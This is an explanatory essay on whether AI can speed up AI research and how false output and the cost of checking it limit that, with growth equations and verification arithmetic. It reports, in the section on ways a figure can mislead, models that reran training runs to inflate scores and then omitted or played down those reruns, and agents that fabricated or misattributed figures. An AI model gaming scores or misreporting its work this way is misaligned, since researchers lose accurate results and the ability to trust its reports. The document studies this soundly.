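# Whether AI can speed up AI research, and how far hallucination limits it

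## What AI research involves and what counts as hallucination

Artificial intelligence (AI) research and development (R&D) is the work of designing, training and testing AI systems. AI companies now delegate a growing share of this work to their existing systems. AISI's *Technical primer*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in November 2026, calls this AI R&D automation and describes the feedback loop it may create, in which better AI systems do more of the research and the research produces better systems. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, quotes an early version of this idea from the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that an "intelligence explosion" would follow the first smarter-than-human machine. How much the loop can yield depends partly on whether the systems' findings are true. Language models,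 the AI systems that do this work, sometimes output false statements in the same fluent prose as true ones, a fault known as hallucination.

A researcher at an AI company might ask a research agent to test overnight whether a change to a training recipe makes a small model more accurate. By morning, the agent has produced code, logs and a short report that the change raised accuracy on a standard test from 81% to 84%. The 84% is wrong, but nothing in the report distinguishes it from the correct figures. If the researcher believes it, a useless change may go into a much larger and more expensive training run. Checking every figure by hand would use up some of the time the agent saved.

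### Models, agents and the measures of progress

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It produces text by making these predictions one after another. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model outputs a command, software executes it, and the result goes back into the model's input, repeating until the task ends. The scaffold is the software around the model, which also supplies memory and often helper agents. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an autonomous research agent if it carries out at least one stage of research and selects its own next action within that stage, which excludes a chatbot that a person prompts at every step.

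Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Researchers measure it in arithmetic operations or, for smaller jobs, in graphics processor (GPU) hours. Much AI research aims to improve algorithmic efficiency, which means reaching a given level of capability with less training compute.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. CORE-Bench, for example, gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and requires it to reproduce the paper's results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had "saturated" the benchmark fifteen months later, scoring close to 100%. But rerunning an experiment from its own code is much easier than devising one, and CORE-Bench doesn't test most of what a research project involves.

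### The stages of a project, and who does them

AI researchers interviewed in 2024 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. They could form hypotheses quickly, but implementation was slow. Agents have since taken over implementation more fully than any other part of the work. The overnight experiment has seven steps: a question, a literature search, a design, code, training runs, analysis and a write-up.

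People still choose most of the questions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorted how the company's researchers used coding agents by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output, even though every category of use grew between January and August. Some systems pick their own topics. *FARS* (2026) describes one that starts from nine suggested topics and may go beyond them. One agent looks for gaps in existing work and drafts proposals, another argues against weak ones, and a third accepts, rejects or sends back the rest. The system admits only ideas it can test automatically, within a fixed budget and without human labelling of data, which rules out a fair number of worthwhile questions.

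The quality of such choices is hard to score. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compares AI-generated ideas with the decisions behind human papers. The best AI idea per paper fully matched 42% of the checklist items about the broad problem, but only 16% of those about the gap in existing research and 12% of those about the method. A mismatch is not always a mistake, since two good researchers given the same literature would also make different choices. Still, the pattern fits the other evidence that agents find the general area more easily than the specific thing worth doing in it.

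AI does most of the routine work in a literature search. The FARS agents search open-access papers and public code, condense what they find and assemble a survey of the field. Human research teams also use AI for this work. The statement on AI use in *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) lists summarising papers, identifying gaps and formatting references among the tasks given to AI, and adds that the authors checked the summaries against the cited papers. That check could reveal an invented reference or a misread finding.

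Design means choosing the baseline (the existing method that a new one has to beat), the data and the measure of success. In the same comparison with human papers, AI designs fully matched 22% of the items on experimental setup and 29% of those on baselines. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which presents an open model for mathematics and search, rates the team's own tasks on a five-level scale of AI autonomy. It puts the design of model architectures and learning algorithms at level 2, where AI follows procedures that people have specified, and experimentation and monitoring at level 4, where AI works independently towards a goal that people have set.

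In a contrasting case, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety in April 2026, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they recovered of the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Agents seem to design experiments well when people have already defined success.

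Coding is the step that has changed most. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that, as of November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Engineers direct and review its work. The figure doesn't measure how much correction the code needed before it was merged. Agents are also much weaker at some kinds of programming than at others. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports an OpenAI estimate that agents succeed without human help on only 25% of tasks that involve writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

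The same estimate for monitoring training runs is 79%. This work takes patience, which suits a machine, and includes a lot of repair. Anthropic describes a routine software upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, where a person would normally have needed two to three days. A research agent also has to run its experiments in a sensible order. The system in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) first runs a preliminary test of whether the idea works at all, then tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and finally removes components one at a time to see which mattered (an ablation study). It leaves the tuning stage once training has stabilised and the code has run on at least two datasets. The last two stages end when the computing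 budget runs out, regardless of how strong the evidence is.

In analysis, agents compute the statistics and draw the charts, but Anthropic says people still have an advantage in judging "which results to trust" and recognising dead ends. That advantage may be shrinking. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone down an unproductive path and showed several models the session up to that point. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the person had proposed the better next step. The best model of November 2025 was judged better 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 64% of the time. Anthropic picked moments when the human choice had gone badly, so the rise over time is more informative than either figure.

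Agents do best at writing up research. When they were given the context and findings, their papers came closest to the human originals in how they framed the research and argued for it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites an automated pipeline whose paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. This makes results harder to judge, because the quality of the prose used to be some guide to how careful the work was.

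Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks across all the steps that agents at OpenAI completed without intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. Any speed-up, meaning the time or effort that work needs without AI divided by what it needs with AI, therefore depends on whether it is measured for a task, a project or the whole field. A researcher may finish one task ten times faster but a whole project only slightly faster, and the field may gain even less.

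### Five ways for a figure to mislead

The Belfer Center at Harvard defines hallucination as plausible-sounding model output that is "factually incorrect or fabricated". A slightly wider definition is useful for research, covering any output presented as fact that is false or has no basis in the model's sources or work. It includes unsupported output because an invented number is worthless as evidence even if it happens to be right.

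The wrong 84% could have come about in several ways.

| What happened overnight | Name | Is 84% in the agent's files? | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run crashed, and the agent filled in a figure | Fabrication | No | A search of the files for the number |
| A different model scored 84%, and the report credits the new recipe with it | Misattribution | Yes, under another run | Tracing the number to the run that produced it |
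| The agent trained the same recipe twenty times and reported only the best score | Reward hacking | Yes | A count of all the runs, or a fresh test |
| The run did score 84%, but some test questions were also in the training data | Honest error | Yes, under the right run | A review of the design, or a replication |

The distinction between the first two rows comes from *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), which examined by hand 256 numerical claims in 18 papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported claims gave numbers that were in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. The obvious automatic check, which looks for the reported value anywhere in the files, can miss most of these errors. In this study it accepted between 87% and 95% of the misattributed numbers. The sample is small and comes from a single benchmark,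 so the proportion of misattributed numbers may well differ elsewhere.

Reward hacking means raising the score on a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve. In the third row, if the new recipe is no better than the old one and its scores are normally distributed around 81% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the best of twenty runs will average about 84%. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports this kind of reward hacking in InnovationEval, a test in which agents had to invent a new training technique. Two leading models reran near-identical training runs and benefited from the random variation. One described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model in training) but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and the other left them out.

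Deliberate deception has no row because it can underlie any of the first three. A model deceives only if it in some sense represents the truth and outputs something else to mislead, and a false sentence looks the same whether or not the model meant to mislead. Alfaqeeh and colleagues point to earlier work that measures honesty, whether a model states what it believes, separately from accuracy. In practice the evidence is often unclear. Owen and Bye had transcripts showing that both models recognised the reruns would inflate their scores, but they still could not tell how much of the behaviour came from intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence.

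Hallucination in the broad sense includes fabrication and misattribution, whatever the motive. A gamed score counts only when the write-up presents it as a real improvement, because the report then contains a claim that the work does not support. An agent that discloses all twenty runs has wasted computing time but misled nobody. Honest error, which is also common among human scientists, does not count because the report accurately describes the work, even though the work is flawed.

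The kind of verification (checking that output is correct) that would help, and how much work it would take, depend on the type of error. A short program can catch a number that appears nowhere in the logs. Catching misattribution requires records that tie each figure to the run behind it, and catching gamed scores requires tests that the agent cannot see or repeat at will. It may take an expert reading the plan or a second team repeating the experiment to catch a flawed design. As Alfaqeeh and colleagues note, tracing a number to its source does not establish that the experiment was sound. Simple software could therefore remove much of the burden if most false results were fabrications, but people would have to do far more of the checking if a large share were subtle misattributions and gamed scores.

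### Three views of the speed-up

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The strongest form of compounding is self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Many writers instead use the term "recursive self-improvement", meaning that AI develops its own successors. AISI reserves that term for full automation with no human intervention, while OpenAI writes of "full" recursive self-improvement, which implies that it can also be partial.

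Others argue that false output and the work of checking it limit how much AI can speed up AI research. Owen and Bye concluded from InnovationEval that a person would have to check all of the AI's research carefully, and that this "undercuts the value of using AI for R&D".

A third group thinks that the tightest limits would remain even if everything AI reported were true. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, and computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks ease. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely, but names chip production and the electricity grid among the possible causes.

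## The case that AI will speed up its own development

The classic argument that AI will speed up its own development comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), written long before any machine could test it. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could design even better ones. Good considered the resulting intelligence explosion certain and called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

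The argument starts from a machine that already outperforms people at everything, so it does not cover the years before such a machine exists. It also doesn't show that each round of improvement takes less time than the one before. If each new design is three times as hard to find as the last, and the designers are only twice as good, progress continues but slows down.

### Starting before full automation

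Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, wrote about the years before full automation in *AIs accelerating AI research*, an April 2023 essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She thought Good's story was too all-or-nothing, because it suggests that people do all the research until a superintelligent machine does all of it. GPT-4, then the leading model, could not take over AI research, but it could write code, suggest experiments and help find bugs. One researcher Cotra knew had put off coding work for six hours because ChatGPT was down.

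In Cotra's version, researchers hand a small part of their work to current models, which makes the next generation somewhat easier to build. That generation can handle harder and more varied tasks, so researchers hand over more work, and the following generation gets a larger boost. Full automation comes only after AI has sped up the field a good deal.

Calculators, search engines and better programming languages also made researchers more productive, but none led to explosive progress. Cotra replied that language models could bring bigger and broader gains than these tools, and that the gains could keep growing with each jump in scale. She acknowledged that the evidence in 2023 was mostly anecdotal. Researchers have since delegated work to language models, at least for coding. But the argument depends on each round of delegation giving a larger boost than the last, which is harder to establish.

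In *Automating AI Research*, published in May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the probability that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at about 60%, and gave 30% for 2027. Anthropic wrote the following month that AI had not reached this point and that reaching it was "not inevitable".

Clark bases the case on a trend across many benchmarks, while accepting that each one is flawed. On SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real problems in public software projects, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. That length grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. Anthropic also asks its models to make a small training program run as fast as possible.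 The average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of four times. Agents did less well at the broader job of turning a raw model into a useful one. The best scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions that human teams produced.

Clark concedes that AI could not yet invent radically new ideas, but doubts that it needs to. Clark describes AI research as mostly methodical engineering, in which people scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and scale it up again. Ideas on the level of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are rare. In Clark's view, a system that could do only the engineering would still improve itself, though more slowly. Clark gives 2027 only a 30% chance because some originality is still needed.

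That reservation has since weakened. In an October 2026 lecture, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, Clark (2026) pointed to AI work on the Navier–Stokes problem and the Jacobian conjecture, and said that AI had often supplied the core insights. Mathematics may still be a favourable case, as Clark had allowed in May. A program can check a formal proof line by line, but it can't check a claim that one training recipe is better than another this way.

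Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human team and no AI. The most bullish of them had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029. They changed their forecasts mainly because METR had estimated that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic.

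### What happens after full automation

Progress could slow down even after a company replaced all its human researchers with AI. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so that the same computers can run two AI researchers. If each further doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows because the problems get harder faster than the workforce grows. If each needs only one and a half times as many, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month and so on, and progress in the toy model becomes infinite after eight months.

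Whether progress accelerates depends on *r*, the number of times research output doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) compares this with human population growth. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million and about 60 years to double from 1.6 billion, because more people grew more food and also found better ways to grow it.

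Forethought, a research organisation, describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI develops better training methods, data and other improvements that need no new hardware. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips.

| Loop | Estimated *r* | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone | Chance in combination |
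|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 1, possibly a little higher | About 50% | – |
| Chip technology | About 4 | About 65% | About 75%, with software |
| Chip production | Above 1 | About 80% | About 90%, with both others |

The odds for software are about even because estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's estimates, which Forethought uses, are 1.4 for training image-recognition systems, 0.8 for computer chess and 1.1 for linear programming, a standard optimisation method. Even the image-recognition figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4. For chips, Forethought starts with a historical *r* of about 5 for all spending on hardware research. It cuts this to 3 because only part of that spending goes on thinking, doubles it because better chips also make it possible to train more capable models, and then lowers it again because the easy improvements are running out.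 The odds are highest for the production loop because twice as many robots could build twice as many robots, and any improvement in their design would raise the total further.

The combined odds are higher because the *r* values of loops that run together add up. But the loops are not independent, since all three would weaken if extra intelligence turned out to help little with research.

Forethought describes the analysis as a rough research note, and the percentages are judgements. They apply only if AI has already automated the work completely and neither regulation nor anything else people do slows it down. The estimates of *r* come from fields in which people did the research. Applying them to AI researchers requires assuming that doubling AI effort yields as much valid research as doubling human effort did, and this assumption matters more for hallucination than the others.

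### The growth equations

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the argument in a form that also covers partial automation. They start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, *L* the amount of research labour and *Ȧ* the rate at which *A* improves. A common form of the Jones equation is:

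*Ȧ* = *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

The exponents are elasticities, so improvements arrive λ% faster with 1% more labour and (1−β)% faster with 1% more existing efficiency. Known techniques help researchers find new ones, which raises 1−β, the self-feedback, but researchers have already used up the easiest ideas, which lowers it. If 1−β equals 1, a fixed number of researchers can keep efficiency growing at a constant percentage rate. If it is below 1, the growth rate falls unless the workforce keeps growing. Economists have found values well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

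Cunningham and colleagues then add AI capability, *C*, which depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute. More capable AI does more research, so a second path now runs from efficiency to capability and from capability to new improvements. They call this the core feedback loop. Its strength is the product of the elasticities along it, because percentages chain: if 1% more efficiency gives *p*% more capability, and 1% more capability gives *q*% more research, then 1% more efficiency gives about *p* × *q*% more research. Writing *s* for the self-feedback, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

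*s* + *p* × *q* > 1

The table gives two invented examples, one on each side of the threshold, that differ only in how much research a gain in capability produces.

| | Weak loop | Strong loop |
|---|---|---|
| Self-feedback, *s* | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Capability from efficiency, *p* | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Research from capability, *q* | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| *s* + *p* × *q* | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Months for each successive doubling of efficiency | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 |

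In both cases, better AI contributes more to research. But with the weak loop, each doubling of efficiency takes about 15% longer than the last. With the strong loop, each takes about 13% less time, and efficiency would become infinite in under eight years if the elasticities never changed. That is impossible, so the elasticities must fall at some point. If the condition is met today, progress is accelerating under its own power, but that doesn't tell us how long the acceleration will last.

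### What false results do to the loop

False output would mainly affect *q*, the research that a gain in capability produces. As an illustration rather than an estimate, suppose that people and AI each contribute 50 units of useful research effort in the strong loop, and that improvements arrive in proportion to the total. If 1% more capability raises AI's contribution by 2%, the total rises by 1%, which gives the *q* of 1.0 in the table.

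Suppose that half of the AI's work is false and that people can identify and discard it without any effort. The AI's useful contribution falls to 25 units, a third of the new total of 75. A 2% rise in a third of the effort raises the whole by only 0.67%. The sum in the condition falls to 0.93, so the acceleration no longer sustains itself. If only a quarter of the AI's work were false, the sum would be 1.09 and the acceleration would still sustain itself. The break-even point in this example is 40% false work.

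Checking makes things worse, because more AI output means more to check. If every ten units of AI output take one unit of human effort to check, *q* drops to 0.57 and the sum to 0.86.

Optimists can use the same arithmetic to argue that a high error rate does less harm to the loop once AI does nearly all the research, and less again if the rate is falling. If AI did all the research, discarding half of its output would halve the speed of progress but leave *q* unchanged, since 1% more capability would still raise the remaining output by 2%. If better models also make fewer mistakes, each gain in capability increases both the amount of work and the share that is usable. In the example where half the output is lost and checking takes no effort, the usable share would have to grow by only about 0.3% for each 1% gain in capability to bring the sum back above 1.

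### How close the loop is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calibration with public data. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and rewrote the condition as three numbers whose product must exceed 1.

The condition depends on three quantities. The first is the return to research, meaning how fast efficiency grows compared with growth in research effort. Both are assumed to triple each year, which gives a return of 1. The second is how much capability rises with efficiency, which is about 6.5 points on the index for a 2.7-fold gain. The third is how much each point raises research productivity. The condition holds if each point raises it by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

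In a year, efficiency triples and the index rises by about seven points. At the threshold, each point raises effective research effort by 15%, compounding continuously, so seven points triple it. It has taken three times the effort to triple efficiency again, so AI would supply the whole of the next year's increase without any new people or chips. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

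To estimate the actual figure, the paper compares Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. The index rose 16 points between the two models, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point. In a year when efficiency triples, that would raise research effort about 1.9 times, well short of the threefold increase the loop needs.

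Cunningham and colleagues infer that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Faster staff also raise total research output by less than the speed-up in their own work, because research depends heavily on computing power. However, the 9% is an average over more than a year, and they believe the effect of each additional point is growing. They do not rule out that the acceleration will cross the threshold in the near future.

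The gap between the present loop's 9% and the 15% threshold is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. The paper's survey of the evidence includes estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves as much as tenfold a year. Using tenfold instead of threefold, with nothing else changed, would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the present loop's 9%. But the threshold would be higher if total research effort is growing faster than the calibration assumes, because the return on that effort would be lower and AI would have to contribute more. Effort may be growing that fast, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

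The paper also describes another way to estimate the effect of each point, by multiplying the value of better AI relative to more AI by the share of research spending that goes to running AI models. Published estimates of that relative value range from 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, running models would have to take up about half of research spending to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even the entire budget would fall slightly short. The companies do not publish this share, and the paper suggests it is still low. But the estimates of relative value come from a 2023 study of much older models, so this is weak evidence against the loop.

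Any acceleration may also be confined to certain kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less where they are hard to check, such as designing a new architecture. If two steps each use half of the computing in a training run, and AI nearly eliminates the computing needed for one, overall efficiency roughly doubles and then stops improving until someone improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They consider a self-sustaining acceleration more likely in the near term for narrow, easily checked abilities than for AI capability in general.

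### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a closely related threshold by treating improvements rather like infections. In epidemiology, the reproduction number is the average number of people that each infected person goes on to infect, and an outbreak grows if it exceeds 1. Burtsev's version measures whether a small gain in AI research ability leads to a larger or a smaller gain in the next generation:

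*R* = χ × *a* ÷ σ

Here *a* is the boost that better AI would give to later research if nothing were lost on the way. χ, which Burtsev calls operational closure, is the fraction of that boost that survives evaluation, integration and training to reach a successor model. σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. For example, if *a* is 3 and σ is 2, *R* is 0.75 when half of the boost survives and 1.2 when 80% does.

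The two thresholds are the same condition in different notation. In the growth equations, 1 − *s* measures how quickly progress gets harder, so dividing the core loop's strength by 1 − *s* gives a reproduction number, *R*. *R* is 0.67 for the weak loop in the earlier table and 1.33 for the strong loop.

Burtsev's version explicitly accounts for unreliable output. The value of χ can be low for a highly autonomous system whose results fail evaluation, and high for a system in which many people evaluate and adopt AI results efficiently. Human review can also become the limit as output grows. This matches the illustration of false results above, except that a failure rate that stayed the same as models improved would act in the equations like a slower overall pace of research, which leaves *R* unchanged. Failures lower *R* when they reduce the benefit of each new improvement, as they would if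 stronger models produced more than reviewers could check.

In this model, fast progress is also distinct from self-amplifying progress. More staff, money or computing power can speed up development without changing *R*, and a loop that has just crossed the threshold may at first look like ordinary growth. So an observed acceleration, even one that AI caused, is not enough to show that the loop sustains itself.

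The time it takes to turn an improvement into a better model limits the speed of any take-off. With an *R* of 1.2 and a development cycle of six months, a small lead takes at least 1.9 years to double, however much research is done in each cycle. Cooperation and copying between laboratories speed up a take-off by raising *R*. If two laboratories each have an *R* of 0.7 alone but pass improvements to each other with a strength of 0.4, the pair has an *R* of 1.1. Estimates for a single company could miss this feedback between laboratories.

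Burtsev simulates several strengths of feedback against a baseline in which human-level AI arrives after 24 years and superintelligence 72 years later. Weak feedback that never crosses the threshold brings human-level AI forward by 2.7 years. The strongest feedback shortens the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence from 72 years to less than six months. Burtsev chose these feedback strengths to show the range of possible behaviour, and no one has measured the real ones, so the dates are not forecasts.

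### Paying for errors with cheap labour

People who expect acceleration can argue that AI labour is plentiful enough to make up for large losses from hallucination. Eth and Davidson make this argument about inefficient AI labour in general, and it can be extended to false output. They estimated that in 2025 the computers needed to train a frontier model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that the number would reach millions within a few years. Even if an AI needed thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, they argue, ten million copies would still do the work of a few thousand experts.

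They also expect the exchange rate to improve quickly, because they estimate that the efficiency of running AI doubles about every six months. At that pace, a fault that wastes nine-tenths of an AI's work delays the loop by about twenty months but doesn't stop it.

Some of the spare labour can go into catching mistakes. In the overnight experiment, an agent reported a false accuracy of 84%. A laboratory could give the same task to several other agents, each starting from scratch. If the first agent had made up the figure, the others would be unlikely to arrive at it. Clark reports that people at the leading laboratories increasingly use AI to write tests and check code, as well as to write the code itself.

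The gain from repetition can be large. If an agent gets a hard problem right only a quarter of the time, eight independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one correct answer, and on average two of the eight are correct. An automated checker that accepts every correct answer and one in ten wrong ones would pass, on average, those two and 0.6 wrong ones, so 77% of the answers it passed would be correct. A second automated checker of the same quality, making its mistakes independently, would raise that to 97% without a person having to read any of the answers.

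The argument's weak point is its assumption that repeated attempts are independent. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and if some test questions had leaked into the training data, every rerun would produce the same misleading 84%. Repetition also takes little computing power only for thinking and coding, because each new training run uses as much as the first. More spending does not always bring more progress either. METR found that agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model stopped making much progress after a few thousand dollars per run.

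Cotra acknowledged in an interview with 80,000 Hours that researchers need techniques that justify relying on what AI systems produce. Without them, people either check everything and slow the work down, or stop checking and "hand the AIs the power to take over". Cotra was worried about AI systems that act against their makers, but researchers face the same choice between speed and checking when AI systems make unintentional mistakes.

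## The case that false output limits the gain

The opposing case starts from the choice Cotra described between checking everything and trusting the output. False output looks like true output, so a user can't tell which parts are false without checking. Checking takes time, and in research an expert usually has to do it. The work as a whole therefore cannot go faster than the checking, however fast the AI produces output.

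*AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI tools for each stage of research, gives examples of false output that looks correct. Generated code may run without errors but implement the wrong algorithm, and charts may look polished but misrepresent the data. In the overnight experiment, a crash would have done less harm than the false 84%, because the researcher would have noticed a crash.

AI may produce an analysis in moments, but checking whether it is reliable can mean reading the original sources, reproducing a result or running a new experiment, according to *Managing Verification Debt* (2026). This takes time even if the analysis turns out to be right. The agent's own account of its work is of limited help. *Research with AI Agents* (Lotz and Wenzel, 2026) says that the logs of an agent's steps are usually too long for a person to read, and that a model's explanations do not reliably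 reflect how it reached its answer.

Checking AI output already takes up part of the time that AI saves. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites a survey of scientists who said that AI saved them time. Of these scientists, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking AI output. Checking reduced the gain for these scientists but did not cancel it, though the figure doesn't show whether they checked enough. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes three teams that worked under time pressure. All three reported that AI produced material faster than they could take it in, and one wrote that it had "no time to consume AI generated results".

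### The checking-time bound

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, turns the argument into a formula. Let *H* be the time a task takes without AI. With AI, the user spends *P* minutes specifying the task, *L* minutes waiting for a draft and *V* minutes checking it. Fixing any errors only adds to the total, so:

speed-up ≤ *H* ÷ (*P* + *L* + *V*)

This is a version of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a faster processor speeds up only part of a job, the rest of the job limits the overall gain.

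Suppose that a task takes 120 minutes unaided. With AI, it takes 10 minutes to specify, 5 to wait and 25 to check.

| Change to the task | Minutes with AI | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 3.0 |
| The AI answers instantly | 35 | 3.4 |
| Checking takes half as long | 27.5 | 4.4 |
| The user does not check | 15 | 8.0 |

An infinitely fast model would raise the maximum speed-up only from 3 to 3.4. Skipping the check raises it to 8, but that figure ignores the time lost to errors that get through. If one draft in five contains an error, the check always finds it and fixing it takes 20 minutes, a task with checking takes 44 minutes on average. Skipping the check saves 29 minutes per task but lets through one error in every five tasks, so it saves time overall only if each error wastes less than 145 minutes later. A false result that puts a useless change into a large training run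 would waste far more.

Lijo applies the bound to GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks. OpenAI announced that frontier models could complete these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure counted only the model's time. An expert took 404 minutes to do one of the tasks and 109 minutes to review an output. If someone reviews every output, even an instant model can't make the work more than 3.7 times faster. The same limit applies to models much better than the GPT-5 of 2025, unless they make the review faster. However, the 109 minutes is how long graders took, and a user who knows the job well may need less.

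### How much checking is worth doing

The bound takes the checking time as given, but users can decide how long to check. In Lijo's model of that decision, a draft contains an error with probability *q*. Finding the error takes κ minutes on average, and each further minute of searching is as likely to find it as the last. An error takes *R* minutes to fix if the user finds it, and takes up *c* minutes later if the user misses it.

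The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about *q* ÷ κ, and finding one saves *c* − *R* minutes. The minute is worth spending only if the expected saving is more than a minute, so checking pays only if the error rate is above:

*q*† = κ ÷ (*c* − *R*)

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and missing it wastes 10 hours. The user therefore saves time overall by not checking if the model is wrong less than about 0.85% of the time (5 ÷ (600 − 10)).

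Above the threshold, the user should keep checking until the chance that the draft contains an undetected error falls to 0.85%. This takes κ × ln(*q* ÷ *q*†) minutes. The table applies the rule to the two-hour task above, with the same 15 minutes for specifying and waiting.

| Drafts with an error | Minutes of checking | Speed-up | Finished work with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 | 3.7 | 0.85% |
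| 10% | 12.3 | 4.2 | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 6.2 | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 7.6 | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 8.0 | 0.5% |

As the model's error rate falls from 20% to 1%, the speed-up doubles, but the finished work contains just as many errors because the user responds to a better model by checking less. It improves only when the error rate falls below the threshold. Faster checking improves quality more. If finding an error took one minute on average instead of five, the threshold would fall to 0.17%, and a user whose model was wrong 10% of the time would check for about 4 minutes instead of 12 and let through a fifth as many errors.

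The table partly supports people who expect acceleration. Each tenfold fall in the error rate cuts checking time by 11.5 minutes, until the user no longer needs to check. Below that error rate, only the time spent specifying the task and waiting limits the speed-up.

The constant 0.85% depends on assumptions about how people search for errors. If the user stops at the first error instead of checking for a set time, slightly more errors get through with a better model, because the user finds fewer errors to stop at and has less reason to search for long. Lijo has not tested the prediction that better models do not reduce errors in the finished work.

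### Misjudging the error rate

The calculation also assumes that users know how often the model is wrong. If they think it is ten times more reliable than it is, they check too little. In Lijo's example, as long as the true error rate is above about 8.5%, they appear to save another 12 minutes per task. But ten times as many errors get through, and once Lijo accounts for those errors, they have lost 33.5 minutes per task. If they underestimate the model's reliability by the same factor, they lose only 7 minutes, because the only harm is extra checking. Lijo therefore recommends erring on the side of trusting the model too little.

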